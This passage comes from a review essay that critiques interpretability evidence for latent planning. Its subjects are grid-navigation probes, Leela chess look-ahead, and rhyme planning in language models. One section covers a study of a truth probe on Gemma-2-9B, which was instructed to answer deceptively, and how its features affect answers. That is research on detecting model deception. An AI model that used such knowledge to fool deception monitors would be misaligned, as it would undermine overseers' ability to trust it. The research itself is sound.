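But a linear probe adds separate contributions from the activation and the coordinates, so it cannot compute whether the coordinates match a goal position stored in the activation. The probe would do badly even if the model stored that position linearly.

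A second probe, the plan decoder, had to predict up to ten future moves from the activations at three tokens. Arghal and colleagues made it output all the moves at once, because a decoder that produced one move at a time could use its earlier guesses to work out the next ones, and might construct a sensible route that the model had never represented. They scored the decoder by the share of routes on which its first *N* moves were all correct. Random guessing would score 0.25^*N*.

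The two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the written reasoning. It got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, every shortest route uses only those two moves. A decoder that knew the goal's direction and picked between the two moves at random would get the first move right 50% of the time and the first five about 3%. It would do better on long prefixes if it also assumed that the agent tends to keep going straight.

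The results therefore don't distinguish a stored plan from a stored map that the decoder uses to work out a route. The longer predictions also rest on few cases, at most 22 of the 300 test routes (7.3%).

Arghal and colleagues varied the decoder's capacity to test whether it was doing the navigation itself. If it were, they argue, larger decoders should consistently do better, but the two-layer decoder beat the four-layer one on activations after reasoning. This is weak evidence that the decoder wasn't navigating, because a larger decoder trained on only 3,000 routes may overfit. The one-layer decoder predicted single moves fairly well (45.5% before reasoning) but got worse quickly on longer sequences, as we would expect if the decoder had to do part of the navigation.

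After the written reasoning, the two-layer decoder's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but from five moves onwards it was more accurate on activations from before the reasoning. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret these results as a shift away from the layout and the longer route and towards the next move.

By that stage, the model's text has usually settled its move, so decoding the move is not evidence of a hidden plan. The move is also almost certain by then, so a decoder with 66.5% accuracy misses much of what determines it.

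They also tested causation by patching activations between grids that required different moves. Patching one layer changed the action in none of 456 runs, while patching all layers at once always changed it. The single-layer patches may have failed only because the original grid was still available at other layers and tokens. The all-layer result is weak evidence about location, because patching every layer at the grid tokens nearly replaces the grid itself.

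In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) claim a much longer horizon, predicting properties of a program that a coding agent is editing, such as whether it will pass its tests, up to about 25 steps ahead. On one benchmark, the AUC for passing all tests fell from about 0.82 for the current program to 0.65 at 25 steps, and was still near 0.60 at 50.

A typical run had only two edits in about 50 steps, so the later program is often the same as the current one. A probe could also predict eventual success by detecting easy tasks rather than a plan. The shuffled-label control rules out neither explanation, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the agents use the information.

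### Baselines from random networks

Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistics without correcting for the number of tests, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond.

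In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive. This is possible because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and the probe can learn which activations go with positive sentences.

A researcher can turn this into a statistical test by comparing the real result with results from *B* random copies. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained network, shows more precisely where or when the information became readable.

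For HRM, this baseline would probably rule out some of the most accurate probes. The network adds the puzzle to its low-level state at every update, so a probe could probably also detect which cells are walls in an untrained copy. For the plan decoder, the baseline would show how well a decoder can predict moves from a scrambled version of the grid.

Beating the baseline still doesn't show use. In the four-coordinate example, training produced all four copies, so the sparse probe would pass.

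### Features aligned with a direction that matters

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, its weights can be a poor guide to which features are responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Erasing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the answers.

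They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find what carried this effect. If feature *i* has activation *fᵢ* and direction *dᵢ*, the output of a probe with direction *w* is approximately

*Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)*

Ranking features by alignment (the size of *w·dᵢ*) ignores how active each feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the output, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds 0.5. The table compares sets of 16 features.

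| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient of the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Low activation cannot fully explain why the most aligned features have so little effect on the model's answers. Removing them shortened the activation by 13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings. It also shifted the probe's output more but flipped half as many answers. Much of their contribution seems to affect the probe but not the model, like the second coordinate in the four-copy example.

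The meaning of the effective features is less clear. In a test of the features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False". These features may carry information about truth, as Tiwari and colleagues believe, but they may also make the answer "True" more likely whatever the statement.

The researchers excluded a second probe, a logistic regression, because its most important features depended on how strongly they penalised large weights during training. Its accuracy stayed between 98 and 100%, but at the strongest penalty it shared almost none of its top 30 features with the unpenalised version (an overlap of 0.07, where 1 means identical lists).

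### When a failed edit is evidence of non-use

In the four-copy example, a newly trained probe would still be over 99% accurate after researchers erased *h₂*, so the failed edit shows only that the network does not need that copy. Subtracting the average of the four coordinates from each one would leave only noise, and a new probe would do no better than chance. If the network still went the right way after that, it could not be getting *y* from these coordinates.

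A failed edit is good evidence that the network doesn't use a variable at a site if:

- A new probe, flexible enough to find other encodings, does no better than a suitable baseline after the edit. In a recurrent network this must also hold at later steps, because the network may recompute the variable.
- Replacing the whole state at the same site with one that has a different value of the variable does change behaviour, on a metric that can register the damage.

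At least some of HRM's states meet the second condition, but comparing probe directions with random ones doesn't establish the first. The single-layer sites in GPT-OSS-20B fail the second condition, so a failed probe edit there wouldn't show whether the model uses its map or plan.

Passing both tests does not rule out a copy elsewhere in the network. Erasing every readable trace of a variable can also remove other information correlated with it, so any harm to behaviour may come from losing that other information.

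## Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is easier to study than a language model that reads a map. The language model can hold the information it needs at any token, so researchers have little to guide them in choosing where to intervene. Leela's network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares of the board, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The logit of a move depends on the final activations at only two squares, the source (which the piece leaves) and the target (where it lands). Information about the next move must therefore end up on those two squares, and information about later moves may be on the source and target squares of those moves.

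Leela normally uses this network to guide a search that explicitly tries out moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, left out the search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself in a single pass through its 15 layers. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count both sides' moves, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead along this line, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

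### Patching the squares of later moves

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning line. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller network does not. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the corrupted board.

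Patching the changed square had the largest effect in early layers, and patching the first move's target had the largest effect in late layers. In middle layers, the third move's target stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching whichever other square had the strongest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. This comparison is demanding because it uses the maximum from about 60 squares. The patch copies the square's whole state, so no training procedure could have inflated the effect.

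Jenner and colleagues patched each of the 360 attention heads to see how the information reaches the first move's target square. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. In L12H12, zeroing the single entry that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

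The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, a rook head could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked information flowing from the third move's target square to other squares through the heads for the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

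Finally, they trained a probe with the same form as an attention entry. Given the first move's target, it scores every square *y* as a candidate for the third move's target:

*score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first target))*

Here *h* is a square's activations, and *U* and *V* are trained matrices. The probe picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. That baseline probably makes the margin look too large, because a predictor that knew the rules of chess could do better than 15% from the board alone. The patching results, unlike the probe, are evidence that the network uses this information.

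These experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They link this look-ahead to L12H12 in only a minority of puzzles. They can't show how often look-ahead determines the move Leela plays, because the researchers discarded every puzzle that Leela gets wrong.

### What the filters select

The puzzle filter kept 2.5% of the original set. It selected puzzles where the small network gave the winning moves a low probability, Leela gave each of them at least 50%, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. A forced reply gives a definite third move to look for, but it also limits the results to single lines of play, not positions with many reasonable continuations.

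Leela has about 109 million parameters and the small network has 390,000, so Leela could do better on a puzzle by looking ahead or just because it has learned more patterns. An experienced player may recognise a standard sacrifice and mate without calculating it, and the filter would keep such a puzzle if the small network had not learned the pattern.

The selection of corruptions favours look-ahead more directly. Each corruption had to cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while lowering the small network's log odds by no more than 0.2. Of those that passed, Jenner and colleagues used the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. An enemy pawn that attacks the first move's target would usually fail this test, because it makes the move obviously bad. A change that spoils the follow-up, such as a piece that now guards h4, is more likely to pass.

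The procedure thus tends to pick boards where the important difference concerns the third move. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, and the researchers did not tune the thresholds on their results. But the 1.88 is an average over boards chosen to bring the effect out, so we can't use it to estimate how much the third move matters in ordinary positions. Some of the information in the patch may also be about the current board, such as the fact that h4 is no longer safe. The network still has to connect h4 to g6 to use that fact in deciding about g6, which is why the attention results matter.

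The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This usually happens because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In puzzles where the two squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker but have the same pattern. The exception is L12H12, where zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing the entry from the third move's target square to the first's. The evidence that this head carries look-ahead therefore comes almost entirely from positions where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to.

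### Other heads and other lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight and rook example. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. Longer codes describe longer sequences of moves. The table shows which heads had the largest effect when Cruz patched their outputs.

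| Pattern of target squares | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12 (average effect 0.73) |
| 111 | L11H10, L11H13 |
| 122, 123 | None strong |
| 11223, 11233 | L12H12, then L13H3 |
| 11234 | L12H12, L13H3, L12H17 |
| 11222, 12223 | L12H17 |

Cruz zeroed single entries and found that L12H17 and L13H3 also carry information from the third target to the first. L11H10 and L11H13 carry almost none, so they must affect the move in some other way. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't.

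The 123 puzzles show that whether the network looks ahead is a separate question from how the look-ahead information moves through it. In these puzzles, patching the third move's target still lowers the log odds, but no single head has a strong effect. The most likely explanation is that several heads carry the information in parallel.

In some longer puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's target to the first's. Cruz found similar but weaker signs for the seventh move, where a probe did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz suggests that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in a line, although some puzzle types, such as 12334, don't fit this explanation. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

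Search involves considering more than one line, so Cruz also screened about 4 million puzzles and found 609 in which Leela splits its probability between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. However, the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering the probability of one of two leading moves raises that of the other. The result is evidence that Leela processes both lines, but it could occur without any mechanism inside the network that compares them. It also comes from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

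In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They rewrote its attention and MLP layers as sums of sparse features and identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the two leading moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, though random sets would overlap by 0.2%. In deeper layers, the influential features were concentrated on the move's source and target squares, as expected from how the network calculates its logits.

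Their main example also shows how parallel routes hide a dependence. White can checkmate with the queen on h7 because a bishop on d3 covers that square. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut that connection in all three, the probability of the checkmate fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice each feature's contribution. But subtracting the contribution once already removes the feature, and the second subtraction adds the opposite signal, so the drop to 0.7% does not measure how much the network normally relies on these features.

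### Puzzles solved on the way and missed in the output

Testing whether look-ahead determines the move requires positions where Leela looks ahead but still plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many by reading out the network's top move after every layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles that passed a similar difficulty filter, the right first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They call these forgotten puzzles. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filter.

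A middle layer could favour the right move without look-ahead. In one worked example, the early layers favoured captures and layer 9 favoured a check. In the forgotten puzzles, 78% of the right moves are captures and 77% are checks, so a crude preference for either could temporarily rank the right move first.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this test, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could patch cleanly. The probe found the third move's target square in 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones.

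They then tested whether the right answer depended on the look-ahead. They cut attention entries in the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer.

| Entries cut | Right move loses top place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12, third target to first | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
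| The most attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, third target to first | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The most attended other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The controls are above zero because the right move, whose median probability was 0.39, often led only narrowly, and a small disturbance can reverse such a lead. The contrast is sharper in the last column, which narrow leads do not affect.

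The other 70% of puzzles may also have needed look-ahead, because cutting one entry leaves every other route open. Another head can carry the same information to the first move's target, as L12H17 seems to do in some puzzles. The information can also travel through a third square, or arrive before layer 12. Cutting one more entry raised the rate from 29.9% to 44.4%, which shows that such routes exist. Sandmann and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on how often look-ahead was necessary. That seems right, although some of the 29.9% probably reflects general disturbance, as the control results do.

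"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes L13H3 as a partial backup for L12H12. L13H3 is one layer later, so it could compensate when L12H12 is ablated, as GPT-2's backup heads do when the name-mover heads are ablated. It could equally have carried the same information all along. Ablating L13H3 alone, and measuring its contribution with and without L12H12, would help distinguish these explanations.

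### Where the answer gets lost

The right move ranked first in 44% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13, in 63% after the last layer's attention step, and in none after the MLP that follows. The researchers selected puzzles where the network's output was wrong, so the right move could not rank first at the end, but this selection did not require so much of the drop to occur at one MLP.

However, the last layer improves play overall. Layer 13 ranks a wrong move first in 23% of the puzzles that the full network solves. By these figures, the last layer corrects about 5,500 puzzles and spoils about 3,800. In games between the readouts, the full network is also far stronger, with a rating of 2268 against 1670 for layer 13.

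Sandmann and colleagues attribute the losses to a learned preference for safe play. In 87% of forgotten puzzles, the winning line sacrifices material, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. They checked that the training targets did not favor safe play in these positions. Leela's policy learns to match the move choices of a tree search, and when they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent 93% of its visits on the right move on average.

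To test their explanation, they used a measure of the opponent's threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess program. They calculated the direction in activation space that would make Leela give more weight to reducing those threats, averaged it over ordinary games, and pushed the activations the opposite way on every square at layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles, Leela then solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the direction or its strength. Random directions had much less effect.

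This is good evidence that weakening the preference changes the outcome, but weaker evidence that the network had the solution and suppressed it, because with the same push Leela also solved 34% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them whether or not it had found the answer earlier. Sandmann and colleagues tested a simpler version of this worry, that the direction just favours captures, checks or sacrifices. How well a concept identified such moves partly explained how well it steered the network, but the threat direction worked considerably better than that alone would predict.

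Leela's estimate of its winning chances is another reason for caution. The value output, which is computed from the same final state as the policy, puts the player's chance of winning forgotten positions at only 21.6% on average. After the right move is played, the average rises to 75.6%. Look-ahead may therefore have ranked the right move first in a middle layer without the network ever representing the position as won.

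Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. In the position with the bishop on d3, the network gives the immediate checkmate 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn from g2 raises the checkmate's share to 91.7%, and zeroing an early feature that detects this pawn raises it to 90.6%. They conclude that the network overestimates the need to defend. But zeroing a pawn detector is almost the same as taking the pawn off the board, so the experiment shows which input contributes to the mistake, not which step in the computation goes wrong.

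Steering also does not show where the preference for safe play is located. Steering at layer 2, with a related measure of how exposed the opponent's king is, raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.1%, nearly as much as the best steering at layer 13 (92.5%). Sandmann and colleagues tracked the probability of the right move through the layers in the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered. The probability stayed close to normal through the middle of the network, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer.

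## Rhyme planning in language models

In chess, researchers could search for look-ahead at the squares of later moves. Ordinary text rarely has such obvious places to search, but rhyming couplets do. The rhyme comes at a predictable place, and the last word of the first line limits how the second line can end. A model could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose one before starting the line and write towards it.

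Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, concluded that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects candidate rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features, a separate network that imitates a model's MLPs with sparse features that are easier to interpret. They traced the influences on "rabbit" back through the prompt and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

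They then suppressed those two features and added a feature for "green" from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up a comparison, and when they were suppressed, the model used wording that suited "habit" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injected word often didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote a line ending in "verdant green". The 70% measures how well an injected feature controls the ending, not how often the model plans a rhyme on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest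 that the transcoder may lack some features, or that the model may not always plan.

In the traced graph, the rhyme's sound comes from the word "it" at the end of the first line. The test of different positions steers with features for whole words there, which doesn't test whether later tokens can also get the sound directly from that position.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a stricter definition of planning than being able to decode a future word. A model plans for a word or concept if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

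- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, at least two tokens ahead.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that prepares for it.

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation stops the model from outputting "Austin" after "is". The representation then meets the forward condition. It meets the backward condition only if it also helps produce the word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

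Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Removing them made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong.

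The "accountant" feature seems to promote the word "an" partly through other features that select the article, not just directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features, leaving only the direct route, the interventions had much less effect. They got similar results for "is" and "are" in subtraction problems. Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". Results were weaker for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", since the models had few features for the planned noun and changing them did little.

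### Couplets meet the conditions only in part

Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit for couplets that retrieves the rhyme late in the second line. Features for the rhyme's sound are active at the end of the first line. Other features detect that the second line is nearly over and direct attention back to the end of the first, which brings information about the sound forward.

To change the rhyme, the researchers reversed the sound features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another poem. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given that the 14B model rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention. So the forward condition holds, at least for the sound of the rhyme.

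For the backward condition, they compared the original second line with the one the model wrote under steering. They removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The new rhyme was about equally likely after both, so the model had apparently not chosen its earlier words under steering to set up that rhyme. A few circuits contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night", which may reflect planning a few words ahead.

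In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning. They tested 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the difference between the average activations of first lines with each ending, and added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token. Steering at the first line's last word changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

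This alone is weak evidence of planning. In early layers, the state at the last word mostly represents that word, so changing the state is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that selects a rhyme only at the end of the line would respond in the same way.

Their regeneration test is more informative. They take a finished couplet, remove the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model complete what is left. If the model still tends to choose a word from the intended rhyme family, the second line was leading up to that rhyme. All 23 models did this more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

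The two studies probably disagree partly because of their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, so the model already had the rhyme from the steering, and any contribution from the line itself would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed that source, but their test can also pick up a shared topic. Words such as "light", "night" and "bright" have related meanings, so steering towards "-ight" may make the model write about light. In one of their examples, steering changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light", which could end in "light" because of the line's topic, without the model having planned the rhyme.

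### Replacing the state at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether open models use the line break to plan rhymes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. They trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at different tokens. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, the largest gap was 38 percentage points.

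But a probe can predict the rhyme at the line break even if the model hasn't planned it. If the activations there contain a copy of "fright", the probe can learn that "night" is a likely rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention could bring the rhyme word's identity to the line break even if nothing later uses it there.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of comparing probes with a baseline that uses only the text. In stories written by four models, the probes predicted the type of an event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead. But their clear advantage over predictors that used embeddings of the story so far was limited to the next event. Steering along a probe direction changed the proportion of social events in OLMo but not in Gemma, although the next event was about equally decodable in both.

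To test whether the model uses a state to choose its rhyme, Ma and Rui copied states between poems that differed only in the first line's last word. The paired words were close in meaning but did not rhyme, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", so a change of topic is unlikely to explain any effect. They copied the whole state at a token, rather than only a learned direction, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other poem's word. The table shows the results of copying the state at every layer, with 100 sampled lines per entry.

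| Model | Copied at the first line's last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B responded substantially to the line break. Copying the state at the line break in one layer redirected 63% of lines at best (95% interval 48 to 78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of poems, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

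In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Copying the last word's state works well in early layers and stops working at about that point, just as copying the line break's state begins to work. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the last word's state works even in late layers. Information about the original word has had many layers to reach the line break by then, so later tokens must still be getting the rhyme from the last word. These models are therefore unlikely to rely on a plan at the line break.

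Maar and colleagues found the same division by steering. Steering at the line break was effective only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test the latter. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only the last word or only the line break, but it rhymed much worse when they blocked both. The last word may therefore act as a backup for the line break, or both may contribute all along.

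Even in Gemma-3-27B, these results do not show that the line break holds a planned word. It may hold only the sound that the rhyme must match, which the last word before the break already supplies. Lindsey and colleagues found more specific evidence: features that represented particular words and influenced the wording before the rhyme.

### Five heads with no individual effect

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They replaced the outputs of heads in layers 27 to 45, one head at a time, with the same head's output on the other poem. No single replacement had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the first line's last word, and replaced the top few together. Replacing the top one, two or three heads redirected almost no lines, but replacing the top five redirected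 46%.

Path patching, a stricter version, isolates the route from the last word through five attention heads to the line break. The researchers changed only the last word's state, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the rate achieved by the best whole-state patch. Patching random sets of heads or replacing MLP outputs had no effect.

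Testing one head at a time could miss this group even if every head mattered equally. Suppose five heads each add 1 logit to whichever rhyme they carry, and other sources favour the original rhyme by 5 logits. The original rhyme then starts 10 logits ahead. Switching one head to the other poem takes 1 logit from the original rhyme and gives 1 to the new one, so the lead falls by 2. If only these two rhymes are possible, the results are:

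| Heads switched | Lead of the original rhyme | Chance of the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |

In a sample of 100 lines, a researcher would probably see none redirected by intervening on one head, about two by intervening on three, and about 50 by intervening on five, even though each head shifts the log odds by the same amount. This can happen even if the heads don't compensate for one another the way GPT-2's backup heads do, because each head's effect is too small to change the outcome alone.

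The real heads may work differently from those in the example. Because Ma and Rui added heads in order of attention, the jump from three to five could also mean that the fourth and fifth are especially important, or that the model needs several heads in combination. Measuring log odds after switching each head alone would help. In the example, every such switch lowers the lead by 2, whereas switching a head that works only in combination would change nothing.

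There were too many sets of five heads to test them all. Ranking heads by attention made the search manageable, but it could miss a head that carries the rhyme while dividing its attention among several tokens. Adding more heads didn't always help. With path patching, the share of redirected lines fell to 32% when using the top 15 heads.

### Leverage near the output

A position can also look important because it is close to the output. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with transcoder features and found one position where steering worked, which it at first called the planning site. This was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, not the line break. A correction in July 2026 withdrew the claim to have reproduced the site that Lindsey and colleagues reported, and identified some of the reported feature activations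 as artifacts of reading the wrong internal state.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected features into four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the injection worked best at the last token before the rhyme. Injecting at the line break had essentially no effect on the rhyme.

Jacopin then injected random features and measured each one's effect on the word it most promotes. In the three setups tested, the last token was the most effective position for 10, 9 and 6 of the 10 features, and the remaining features had no clear effect at any position. The effect therefore peaks at the last token mostly because a push towards any word has a short route to the output from there. Editing the Sokoban agent's next-action channels controls its move for a similar reason.

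The size of the effect depends on the feature. The chosen features gave the target word a probability of 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, while no random feature raised the word it promoted most above 0.3%. A strong effect can therefore be specific to a feature even when where the effect occurs is weak evidence of where the model chooses the rhyme.

These prompts ended just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test in which the model wrote the entire last line of a four-line poem after being steered at the preceding line break. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The line then continued normally. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the poem's original rhyme.

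The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but many of those lines contained the injected word itself. Among lines without it, the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose these stricter criteria after seeing the data, but no version of the count showed convincing evidence of a redirected rhyme.

In the most informative test, which used no features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it, and copied the whole state at the line break from one poem to the other at every layer. The first poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The copied states differed between poems, so the line break contained information about the preceding word that the model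 did not use for the rhyme. This result covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely in this format.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering worked several words before the rhyme and had no effect directly before it, the opposite of what Jacopin found. Steering having more influence near the output therefore cannot explain the Claude 3.5 Haiku result.

### Explaining the disagreement

Model size is at most part of the explanation. Within the Gemma-3 family, only the largest model uses the line break, and both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are easier to find in larger Qwen3 models. But Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B does not. Some unidentified difference in training or architecture must also matter.

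The way researchers find features could explain some of the null results. Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a word that the model wrote. Jacopin searched for features whose output directions match rhyming words, which favours features that produce a word immediately over features that represent it for later use. But Ma and Rui, and separately Jacopin, also patched whole states, a method that doesn't involve features, and found no effect at the line break in most models. A poor choice of features therefore can't fully explain the null results in those models.

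Steering strength affects how large an effect looks. Jacopin notes that Lindsey and colleagues report no numerical strength for the poetry experiments. In small models, Jacopin found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui redirected 85 to 95% of lines by steering at the line break with 1.5 times the average difference, while copying the whole state at one layer redirected at most 63%. The two experiments used different poems, but the gap is a reason not to treat a steering score as a measure of how much the model normally relies on a site. The evidence for the location is stronger, because both methods identified the same layers.

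Plans stored in forms or places that the tools miss are harder to rule out. Copying the whole state at the line break would transfer a plan stored there in any form, but the rhyme might still not change if the model can recover the original one from the last word before the break. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar problem in stories. Probes on the prompt's last token could predict which animal a model would introduce, but copying that token's state from another prompt at every layer produced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. The model may not have chosen an animal yet, or the choice may also have depended on earlier tokens.

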